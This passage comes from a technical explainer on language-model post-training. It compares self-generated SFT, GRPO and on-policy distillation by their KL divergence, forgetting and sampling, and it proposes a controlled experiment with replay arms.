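Learning the task accounts for very little of either KL. Raising accuracy from 40% to 60% requires a KL of only 0.08 nats, and raising it to 99% requires about 2. If Chen and colleagues' figures are in nats per answer, both methods changed the model in many ways unrelated to accuracy, and Self-SFT did so much more.

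The runs differed in more than the time of sampling:

| | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per prompt | 5, sampled before training | 5 on each of two passes |
| Uses of each output | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs | Discarded | Pushed down |
| All five outputs correct | Full weight on each | No update from the reward |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | None | 0.05 |

The penalty directly limits KL, so some of the gap in KL may come from the penalty rather than from sampling. But the penalty poorly explains the gap in forgetting, since GRPO without it showed similarly little forgetting on MMLU. Chen and colleagues give no KL values for those runs.

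#### Finite samples and repeated passes

Five samples represent the full distribution of correct answers poorly, but GRPO also draws five at a time, so the small sample can explain the difference only if reusing it matters too. The researchers measured KL on evaluation prompts, so memorising five answers to a training question would raise it only if that changed how the model answered new questions, for example by making it more confident in general.

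Repetition, which Iterative-SFT avoids, makes such memorising more likely. But Self-SFT used each output only twice, and in Ren and colleagues' experiment, eight passes over a small dataset even improved transfer. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to cause a 35-point loss, though it may matter more when each update is large.

#### Step size

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is high for full fine-tuning. At their lower rate, the model forgot less but also learned less. When Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on MMLU using a larger model's answers, gentler settings removed most of the forgetting without reducing the gain. If training on a different model's outputs can cause so little forgetting, training on the starting model's own outputs probably doesn't have to cause heavy forgetting either.

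The two methods may also have averaged over different numbers of outputs. Chen and colleagues give a batch size of 128 for MMLU but don't say what it counts, which is usually outputs in SFT and often prompts in GRPO. If they followed those conventions and the starting model is right half the time, Self-SFT would collect about 30,000 correct outputs from 12,000 prompts. Over two passes, it would make about 470 updates, each averaged over 128 outputs. GRPO would make about 190 updates, each averaged over 640 outputs and therefore less noisy.

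GRPO also stops learning from problems the model always answers correctly, while Self-SFT keeps training on them. Filtering removes none of the model's answers to these problems, so SFT on those answers is the same as the unfiltered experiment by Thinking Machines, and each batch adds noise but no useful direction.

Training on mastered problems can't be the whole explanation, because 0/1 REINFORCE also trains on them, and Chen and colleagues' larger models lost almost no accuracy on MMLU with it. Its first update has the same average direction as Self-SFT's, so some of the later difference must come from fresh sampling, the size of the updates, or both.

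#### Stale outputs

In the bell-curve example, old outputs pull a model back towards its starting point. They can affect a large network more strongly, because an output that has become unlikely under the model produces a larger update. Suppose the starting model opened its answers in two equally likely ways, and training has since raised the probability of one to 0.9. The size of the update on the logit is 1 minus the probability of the sampled opening. With fresh samples, the average size is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With samples stored from the starting model, it is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, almost three times as large.

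The larger update corrects the model on this one choice, but the same parameters also handle other tasks, which a big correction to an answer's wording may disrupt. Khan and colleagues explain forgetting in SFT similarly. They suggest that the model moves on to other valid answers, and training on fixed targets then pulls it back. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, since answers stored from other checkpoints also become stale.

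The shuffled replay by Tang and colleagues and the comparison with Iterative-SFT both suggest that stale outputs are worse than fresh ones. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that stale outputs need not be harmful, because a larger model's answers were never on-policy and still caused little forgetting with gentler settings. These findings are compatible if stale or repeated outputs do most of their damage when the steps are large. Fresh sampling would then protect a model from settings that are too aggressive for SFT. Clipping, which limits how far the probability of each stored output can rise, might provide some of the same protection.

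If step size explains the forgetting, self-SFT on MMLU with smaller steps should be able to match GRPO's gain with far less than 35 points of forgetting. The two learning rates Chen and colleagues used are not enough to test this. If self-SFT still caused heavy forgetting at every setting where the model learned the task, the age or reuse of the outputs would be a much more likely cause than step size.

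## Same teacher, different sampler: on-policy distillation

Comparisons of SFT and RL usually change the feedback along with the sampler. Distillation allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can change the sampler while keeping the same teacher model as supervisor. In *off-policy distillation*, the student learns from outputs the teacher wrote, and in on-policy distillation it learns from its own outputs.

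*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy sampling with the same teacher, loss and learning rate. The two gave almost the same accuracy and similar forgetting, although on-policy training did better on a harder version of one task. The best-known results for on-policy distillation, from the Qwen3 team and Thinking Machines, come from less controlled comparisons.

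### How one training step works

Thinking Machines built its version on top of existing RL software. Each step has four parts:

1. The student samples outputs for a batch of prompts and records the log-probability of every token it chose.
2. The teacher reads each output in a single pass and returns the log-probability it would have given each of those tokens, given the prompt and the student's text up to that point.
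3. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the token's advantage.
4. The update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by its advantage, and the student samples again.

The advantage of a token is

$$A = \log q - \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gave the token and $q$ is the probability that the teacher gives it after the same prompt and *prefix*, the text before the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$, and the update makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the advantage is +1.39. Averaged over the student's choices at one position, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL there.

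Each token's update doesn't depend on anything that comes after it. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

Because the update ignores later tokens, it is a biased estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL between whole outputs. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring them gives a tighter upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate. The bound grows with the square of the output length, compared with the fourth power for the unbiased version.

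### Why errors might compound

The usual argument for training on the student's own text comes from research on imitation learning, in particular a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. Suppose the teacher always picks the one right token, and the student picks a different one with average probability $\varepsilon$ *on prefixes the teacher wrote*. In use, the student writes its own prefixes, so after its first mistake it may face text unlike anything in its training data. In the worst case, every later token is wrong too.

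If each wrong token costs 1 and the output has $T$ tokens, a first mistake at position $t$ costs at most $T - t + 1$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error probability at that position. Then

$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\leq\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token and never recovers from an error, doubling the output from 100 to 200 tokens nearly quadruples the average number of wrong tokens, from about 5 to about 19.

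Now suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate on prefixes *it* wrote. Start with an output written entirely by the teacher and hand positions over to the student one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover adds at most $u\,\varepsilon_t$ to the expected cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong token can cost if the teacher writes everything after it. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives

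$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\leq\; u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

This is linear in length if $u$ does not grow with $T$. To get a low error rate on the student's own prefixes, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the current student acts, the teacher labels what it should have done, and the student retrains on all the labels collected so far. Their guarantee applies to the best of the students produced over many rounds. It assumes that some available student would agree closely with the teacher on the collected data. It also assumes that the learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed student would have, which nobody can promise for a large neural network.

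The size of $u$ matters most for language models. A teacher that can correct a mistake keeps $u$ small. If a long solution contains a false step that the teacher would not repair, one wrong token may ruin everything after it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound becomes quadratic again.

The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic about SFT. It assumes only a low error rate per token, whereas the SFT loss measures how well the student matches the teacher's distribution over whole outputs. If the forward KL between those distributions is $\delta$, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in their success rates to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. A KL of 0.02 nats allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points, whether the output has ten tokens or ten thousand. Longer outputs are still harder to fit, because $\delta$ is a sum over tokens, but this limit adds no further penalty for compounding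 errors.

Theory can therefore support a large advantage for on-policy training or almost none. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results of both kinds. Foster and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees for SFT-style imitation, assuming the student can represent the teacher's policy. Sriraman and colleagues (2026) showed that when the teacher is noisy, the number of stored examples needed to match the clean teacher can grow exponentially with length. They also showed that an on-policy algorithm avoids this if it knows the form of the noise.

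### What usually changes along with the sampler

SFT on a teacher's outputs trains the student on one token at each position, sampled from the teacher's distribution. The loss on that token is a one-sample estimate of the forward KL, up to a constant. On-policy distillation samples the token from the student's distribution and uses the teacher's graded score for it to form a one-sample estimate of the reverse KL. Switching from SFT to on-policy distillation therefore changes the sampler, the direction of the KL, and the feedback on each token all at once.

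These changes are independent. A teacher can supply its full next-token distribution after any prefix, regardless of where the prefix came from, and the experimenter can then compute the KL divergence in either direction. This gives four combinations of sampler and KL direction.

The direction of the KL divergence strongly affects individual updates. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives the second a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.3. Under forward KL, the step on that token's logit is proportional to the gap, 0.299. Under reverse KL, the step includes the student's small probability as a factor, so it is only about 0.006. Reverse KL is therefore slow to teach a student something it almost never writes. It can also produce very large updates when the student favours a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Piskorz and colleagues prove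 that small changes in the model that writes the prefixes cause only small changes in the forward-KL update, and that no such limit holds in general for reverse KL.

With one teacher and a sufficiently flexible student, both KL directions lead to an exact copy of the teacher. With several teachers, Di and colleagues show that forward KL leads to the average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL leads to their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. If an expert gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99 and a second teacher guesses at 0.5, the average is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.91. But if the second teacher gives the right answer only 0.0001, the average is still 0.50 while the geometric mean is 0.09. They suggest treating the starting model as one of the teachers, which would extend the contrast to training that also penalises distance from the starting model.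 Their analysis pairs each sampler with its usual KL direction, so it explains how the two combinations differ but doesn't separate the effect of the sampler from that of the KL direction.

### Changing the sampler and the loss separately

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made an early attempt to separate these choices. They varied the fraction of training outputs that the student generated (none, half or all) and, independently, the divergence (forward KL, reverse KL and three blends of the two). The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, already fine-tuned on the task, and the teacher had about 3 billion.

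Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarising news, 1.7 times as much in translation, and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. In summarising and mathematics, on-policy distillation used forward KL, as the standard baseline did, so a switch to reverse KL cannot explain those gains. In mathematics, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share passed 25%.

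One baseline used the teacher's full distributions, but on reference outputs such as human-written summaries. The other used text written by the teacher, but trained on single tokens. Neither comparison kept the full distributions and changed only whether the teacher or the student wrote the prefixes. The best divergence also depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL in training a model to follow varied instructions, while the blends did best in translation.

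#### The four combinations with one fixed teacher

Piskorz and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2026. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on medical questions, science questions and a three-number version of Countdown, then froze each one and used it to teach a 1-billion-parameter student. All four combinations computed the KL over the whole vocabulary, so every student received the same kind of feedback on each token. They used two learning rates and three random seeds, and each run lasted 150 steps.

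The best on-policy setting averaged 72% on held-out questions, and the best off-policy setting averaged 73%. The direction of the KL mattered more than the sampler. Forward KL scored 71% to 73% with either sampler and at either learning rate, while reverse KL scored from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting increased with the learning rate. At $10^{-5}$, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at $5\times10^{-5}$ it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep on Countdown, the off-policy students forgot slightly less than the on-policy students at nearly every rate. These results support Joshi and colleagues' finding that gentler settings can remove most forgetting under SFT. They also count against the idea that fresh samples protect a model from overly large steps, at least when a teacher supplies full distributions.

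They then varied the sampler continuously. At each position, they mixed the two models' log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi_\lambda = \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\log \pi_S + \tfrac{1-\lambda}{2}\log \pi_T + \text{constant}$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The text comes from the teacher at $\lambda = -1$ and from the student at $\lambda = 1$. At the lower learning rate, accuracy under forward KL varied by only 5.2 points over the whole range of $\lambda$. Reverse KL worked well on text close to the student's own but poorly on text close to the teacher's. On-policy sampling would therefore seem essential to a researcher who used reverse KL in both arms, but not to one who used forward KL, who would find that it made little difference.

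The sampler did matter on a harder version of the game. When the researchers tested students on four numbers after training them on three, those trained on more of their own text scored 10% to 15% higher, under both directions of KL. This is the best evidence in the study for on-policy sampling, because neither the teacher nor the loss can explain the difference. But the advantage did not reliably last through later training. After 300 steps of RL on four-number problems, the best results came from off-policy students that had started near zero.

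The sampler also affected which incidental habits the student learned from the teacher. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students in three of the four arms switched to Spanish almost completely. Only the combination of student-written text and reverse KL left most answers in English, probably because the teacher still gave English continuations reasonable probability after an English prefix, and reverse KL let the student keep producing them.

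The main experiments used answers of only about 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. In a follow-up with mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL scored highest. But the researchers ran each setting only once and chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test itself, and all the scores fell between 53.3% and 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training. It is still unknown whether the sampler matters more for outputs of many thousands of tokens.

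### The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines results

Much of the recent interest in on-policy distillation comes from a table in the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Thinking Machines reproduces. The table includes results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
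|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the GPU time. But both methods sample from the student, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of on-policy sampling. It reflects the teacher's detailed feedback and whatever the teacher knew that the student did not discover through RL. The 19-point gain over the first row doesn't isolate the effect of sampling either, because the model in that row received no further training. To isolate it, the experiment would have needed to give that model another 1,800 GPU hours of off-policy distillation.

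Thinking Machines tried to make that comparison. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts answered by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, then continued with on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | Measured |
| SFT on 2 million prompts | About 70% | Extrapolated from the earlier trend |
| RL | 68% | The Qwen3 report; cost estimated |
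| SFT on 400,000 prompts, then on-policy distillation | 70% | Measured |

The on-policy stage took about 150 steps and 77,000 prompts, with four outputs per prompt. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would take 9 times as much computation if its dataset already exists and about 30 times as much if the teacher has to write it. Both estimates depend on an SFT run that nobody carried out. The company assumed that accuracy would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, gaining 10 points from five times the data. If the slope were a fifth shallower, SFT would need about 3 million prompts to reach 70%, and if the trend levelled off, it might never reach that accuracy.

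The teachers also differed: QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's outputs because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B. Some of the rapid gain may therefore come from a teacher that suited the student better. In this experiment and Qwen3's, the on-policy arm started from a checkpoint already trained off-policy, so the results support using on-policy distillation as a second stage rather than as a replacement for SFT.

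Another experiment shows how much the token-level feedback contributes. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy reached the RL model's score in under 10 steps. Both runs sampled from the model being trained, so the speed must come from the feedback. The comparison doesn't count the RL run that produced the teacher.

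#### Recovering lost instruction following

Thinking Machines also used the method to repair the damage from training Qwen3-8B on company documents. That training had cut the model's IFEval score from 85% to 45%, or to 79% when chat answers were mixed in. Thinking Machines took the 79% model and distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts. The score rose to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

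The recovery was therefore 4 points, not the 38 suggested by a comparison with the worst model. It shows that using a model's earlier version as the teacher can restore lost behaviour without erasing what the model has learned since. The experiment didn't include training the same model on the teacher's stored answers after it had trained on the documents, so the result doesn't show that the repair had to be on-policy.

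### A teacher made from the student's own prompt

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT, uses a copy of the student as the teacher. The teacher gets the same prompt as the student, plus a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own words. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT as a way to learn on-policy from demonstrations when there is no reward.

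On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42% of the time without a demonstration in its prompt and 100% of the time with one. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original than a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT; its KL was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the SFT model. Some of SDFT's low forgetting may therefore come from using a teacher close to the original model, regardless of where the training text comes from.

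To test this, the researchers kept the prompted teacher and changed the sampler. One arm trained by SFT on the teacher's answers, another matched the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of those answers, and SDFT matched them on the student's own answers. Both offline arms did better than a model trained by SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither matched SDFT. The second offline arm is close to an ideal control. Its main weakness is that SDFT's teacher was a moving average of the student and so improved during training, while the stored answers stayed the same. The test also covered only one task.

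This result seems to conflict with the finding by Piskorz and colleagues that the sampler barely affects accuracy. The type of teacher may explain the difference. A teacher with a demonstration in its prompt can write things that the student has no basis for, and training on that text teaches the student to guess at information it lacks. An ordinary teacher gets the same prompt as the student. Even SDFT students sometimes opened their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. They also found that forward KL worked best, which fits the Spanish experiment, where student-written text preserved the student's style only when combined with reverse KL.

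In several of SDFT's other wins over SFT, SDFT had better supervision as well as a different sampler. On a medical task whose demonstrations contained no reasoning, SFT lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. SFT also shortened the answers by almost a third, probably because the model learned to copy the brief demonstrations. SDFT's teacher could write out its reasoning, so the two methods had very different targets.

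SDFT depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. *iSDFT* (2026) describes SDFT as a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it treats the prompted teacher as the complete solution at every step instead of as a direction to move in. On that view, nothing in the loss keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour, which is consistent with the heavy forgetting Joshi and colleagues saw at high learning rates.

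### When on-policy distillation fails

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, taught the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, with two teachers of similar mathematical ability. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student trained further with RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The student didn't improve when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

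The researchers then reversed the first experiment and made JustRL-1.5B the student. When the teacher was the model it had been trained from, the student lost everything it had gained from RL. R1-Distill-7B had almost the same effect as a teacher, even though it scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's choice of words after each prefix, and the loss does not directly include the teacher's accuracy. The researchers conclude that a teacher must provide knowledge that was not already in the student's training, and that a larger model trained on the same data may not do so.

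The second condition they propose is a compatible way of reasoning, which they measure by how many of the most likely next tokens the two models share. In one successful run, this overlap rose from 72% to 91%. In another experiment, a base model learned more from a teacher with high initial overlap than from an equally accurate one with low overlap. However, the high-overlap teacher had also been trained on the problems used for distillation. Li and colleagues show elsewhere that using a teacher's own training problems improves the results, so overlap may not fully explain the difference.

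SFT can repair low overlap before on-policy distillation begins. When the student first trained on 200,000 answers from the poorly matched teacher, on-policy distillation was more stable and ended at a higher score. The control skipped SFT and received no equivalent extra training, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT was the best use of the extra computation. It does suggest why the Qwen3 and Thinking Machines recipes both begin off-policy.

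#### Long outputs

On-policy training becomes unstable on long outputs, where it should help most according to the compounding-error argument. Li and colleagues got their best results with outputs limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training broke down late in the run. In the longest setting, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its outputs, then closer to the beginning.

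The teacher seems less able to rescue a solution the more of it the student has written. In one experiment, the teacher finished student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens that had been cut off at different points. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 points compared with the student's own ending, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. The linear bound depends on the teacher being able to recover from the student's mistakes, and this experiment tests that almost directly. The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat, because solutions that long probably include many in which the student was already stuck.

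Fu and colleagues found a related failure in repetitive outputs. Once a student has written the same sentence several times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another repetition, so each repeated token receives a good score. The gaps between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities also became more extreme later in the output. Off-policy distillation avoids this during training because the teacher continues only its own text.

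Some failures have a simpler cause, which is that the student and teacher may split the same marker, such as the one that opens a reasoning section, into different tokens. The teacher then gives the text a lower score than it would if the marker were split differently. With a Qwen2.5-7B student, ignoring these markers raised the average over five mathematics tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. The size of this gain is uncertain because 3.3 of the 4.3 points came from solving five more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

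Comparing the two models over the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student chose, gave 41.7% without masking. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar change, though they used the student's most likely tokens and a teacher derived from the student. Single-token scores may be adequate when the models are closely related and less reliable when they are not.

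#### Positions with many good continuations

Reverse KL can also cause problems when the teacher is uncertain about the next token. At the start of a sentence, for example, many words may be acceptable, but reverse KL tends to concentrate the student on a few of them. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, report that this reduces the variety of the student's outputs and makes the training signal unstable where the teacher is uncertain. They added forward KL wherever the teacher's distribution was spread out. With this change, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right rose by 1.4 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

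The student still wrote all the training text, so on-policy sampling does not necessarily cause the loss of variety. Piskorz and colleagues likewise found in Countdown that, among students trained on their own text, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on a single attempt, but forward KL did significantly better with ten attempts.

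## Building a comparison that isolates the sampling procedure

A small laboratory could separate the effects of source, timing and order by running six arms that share one loss and differ only in their outputs or starting checkpoint. The design below is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above. Tang and colleagues compared live training with ordered and shuffled replay, but for preference pairs. Chen and colleagues used frozen samples and an external source for SFT.

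| Arm | Starting checkpoint | Outputs used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | A | Correct outputs that the current model has just written |
| Exact replay | A | The live run's outputs, in the same order |
| Shuffled replay | A | The live run's outputs, in a random order |
| Crossed replay | B | The live run's outputs, in the same order |
| Frozen samples | A | Correct outputs from A, all sampled before training |
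| External outputs | A | Correct outputs from another model, all sampled before training |

Every arm uses the SFT loss with a weight of 1 on each correct output. On fresh outputs, this is REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward, apart from the step size, so the live run is RL in its simplest form. A later GRPO arm could measure what training on wrong outputs adds.

The live run has to come first because the other arms depend on its record. The record should contain the token sequences, their weights, how they were divided into batches, the optimiser settings and the probability that the sampling software gave each token. At each update, the frozen and external arms use the same prompts as the live run, with the same number of correct outputs for each prompt.

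### What each contrast measures

The difference between the live run and the exact replay measures only numerical noise, because the two runs should be identical. A large difference means the record is incomplete or the hardware behaved differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies changes in batch size as the largest source of variation in text generation, because they alter the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The replay should therefore keep the original batch sizes.

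Comparing the shuffled replay with the exact replay measures the effect of order. A simple shuffle also changes when each problem appears, which could put hard problems earlier in training. To avoid this, the experimenter can keep the schedule of problems fixed and exchange only outputs that answer the same problem. With ten rounds of training, a random exchange moves an output by 3.3 rounds on average. The move may be earlier or later, so the comparison does not measure the effect of old data alone.

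The frozen samples all come from the start of training, while the shuffled outputs come from the whole run. Comparing them measures the effect of when the outputs were sampled, but it also captures a difference in coverage, because the later model may use methods that A almost never used. Refreshing the frozen samples every two or five rounds would show whether forgetting grows steadily with their age.

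The external outputs and the frozen samples both stay fixed during training, so the difference between them is their source. Comparing the external outputs with the live run would mix the effects of source, sampling date and order. Matching the two fixed sets on length can still skew their comparison. If the external model usually writes long solutions, matching keeps only its unusually short ones, which may be worse examples of its reasoning.

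### Yoked controls and the second checkpoint

Crossed replay resembles a *yoked control*, a design from animal psychology in which one animal's behaviour determines what another experiences. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Held and Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to opposite ends of a pivoting bar. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other in a gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight normally. Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their paired Atari agents on this experiment.

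Church argued in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design* (1964) that differences between the two animals in a yoked pair can produce a consistent difference between the groups, even if control over events has no effect. The active animal receives events at moments that depend on its own state, and those moments may not suit its partner. Experimenters can't remove this problem by copying the first animal exactly, but they can easily copy a language model, and the exact replay uses such a copy.

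Crossed replay brings the problem back on purpose, because checkpoint B differs from A. If B forgets more, A's outputs may suit it badly, or B may simply forget more whatever it trains on. The remedy is to give B its own live run and replay each record into the other checkpoint. Let $F(A,b)$ be the forgetting when A trains on B's record, and so on. The effect of poor fit between outputs and learner is then

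$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(A,b) + F(B,a) - F(A,a) - F(B,b)\big]$$

Suppose that A forgets 3 points on its own record and 6 on B's, while B forgets 5 on its own record and 8 on A's. The formula gives 3 points. Comparing only B on A's record with A's live run would give 5 points, 2 of which reflect B's greater tendency to forget. B should share A's tokeniser and have a similar starting accuracy, so a copy of A trained briefly on other data would do.

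### When "on-policy" outputs are off-policy

The live run is on-policy only if the model that generates the outputs matches the model being trained. In most RL software, the two differ slightly. One program, the *inference engine*, generates text quickly, and another, the *trainer*, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token.

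Let $q$ be the inference engine's probability for a token. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the trainer's probability with the weights that the engine used, and $p$ its probability with the current weights. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}$$

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call the first term the policy lag and the second the numerical discrepancy. The discrepancy stayed roughly constant during their training runs, while the lag grew as the trainer updated the weights. More consistent arithmetic reduces the discrepancy but, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out, not the lag that comes from making several updates on one batch or from sampling while training continues.

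Numerical differences between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can be enough to ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM, a common inference engine, with a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers used REINFORCE to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached 0.534. A smaller dense model, which has no such routing, was also less stable with vLLM. The researchers repeated the comparison with GRPO under three random seeds.

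An exact replay would not reveal this fault, because it would reproduce the decline. An experimenter who compared the late vLLM checkpoint with SFT might then blame on-policy training for a software problem.

Using a small dense model reduces the risk of a large mismatch between the program that generates outputs and the one that trains on them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found only small differences between the two programs in a dense model, consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few differences were very large, partly because tiny numerical changes sent tokens to different parts of the network.

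The same disagreement also matters more where the model is unsure. If the trainer's odds for a token are $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the engine's, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q} = p_{\text{old}} + (1-p_{\text{old}})\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When the trainer's odds are twice the engine's, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with $p_{\text{old}} = 0.1$ but only 1.01 for one with $p_{\text{old}} = 0.99$.

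The simplest precaution is to sample with the trainer's own code, but this is slow. A faster option is to use the GPU routines reported in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, which give vLLM and a common trainer identical probabilities. Another is to use the 16-bit format FP16 instead of bfloat16 in both programs. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites evidence that this substantially reduces the difference between their probabilities.

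The experimenter should also sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, and pass token IDs instead of text to the trainer. They should check whether the software postpones long outputs to a later batch, because the mix of outputs would then depend on how long each one took to generate.

The experimenter should log the largest differences in log-probability between the programs as well as the average, because the average can be small even when the programs disagree on some tokens. In the GRPO runs with vLLM, the average difference was small, but some tokens differed by nearly 1.0, a probability ratio of about 2.7.

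#### Why the arms leave out wrong outputs

Policy lag hurt performance far more than numerical discrepancy did when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, with rewards of +1 and −1. Sampling from the current model raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. When all the outputs came from the starting model, accuracy fell to 0.2% without correction and reached 32.0% with the best correction they tried.

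This is strong evidence that timing can matter, because the same starting model, tasks and rewards gave opposite results. The result comes from a single learning rate, however, and from training that pushes down wrong outputs. At any point in an output, the average update can be split into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[a]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(a,s), \qquad \mathbb{E}_q[s] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

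Here $s$ is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the next token, and $a$ is the expected advantage after that token. The first part moves the trainer towards the sampler if the average advantage is positive and away from it if negative. Moving away widens the gap and can make the next step away larger.

With weights of 0 and 1, the average cannot be negative, so this part of the update can only pull the model towards the sampler. The six arms therefore avoid one cause of collapse that could hide the effects of source and order, but their results may not apply to GRPO.

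### Equal updates, outputs and tokens

A live run produces more correct outputs as the model improves, so keeping all of them gives it more training data than the frozen arm. In an invented example, an experiment uses 1,000 prompts and draws five samples for each prompt in every round. If the pass rate rises steadily from 30% to 60% over ten rounds, the first round gives 1,500 correct outputs, the last gives 3,000, and the total is about 22,500.

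Sampling from the starting model with the same budget would give 1,500 correct outputs per round, or 15,000 in total. With 100 outputs per update, the live run would make 225 updates and the frozen arm 150, so any difference in forgetting could come from the extra 75 updates.

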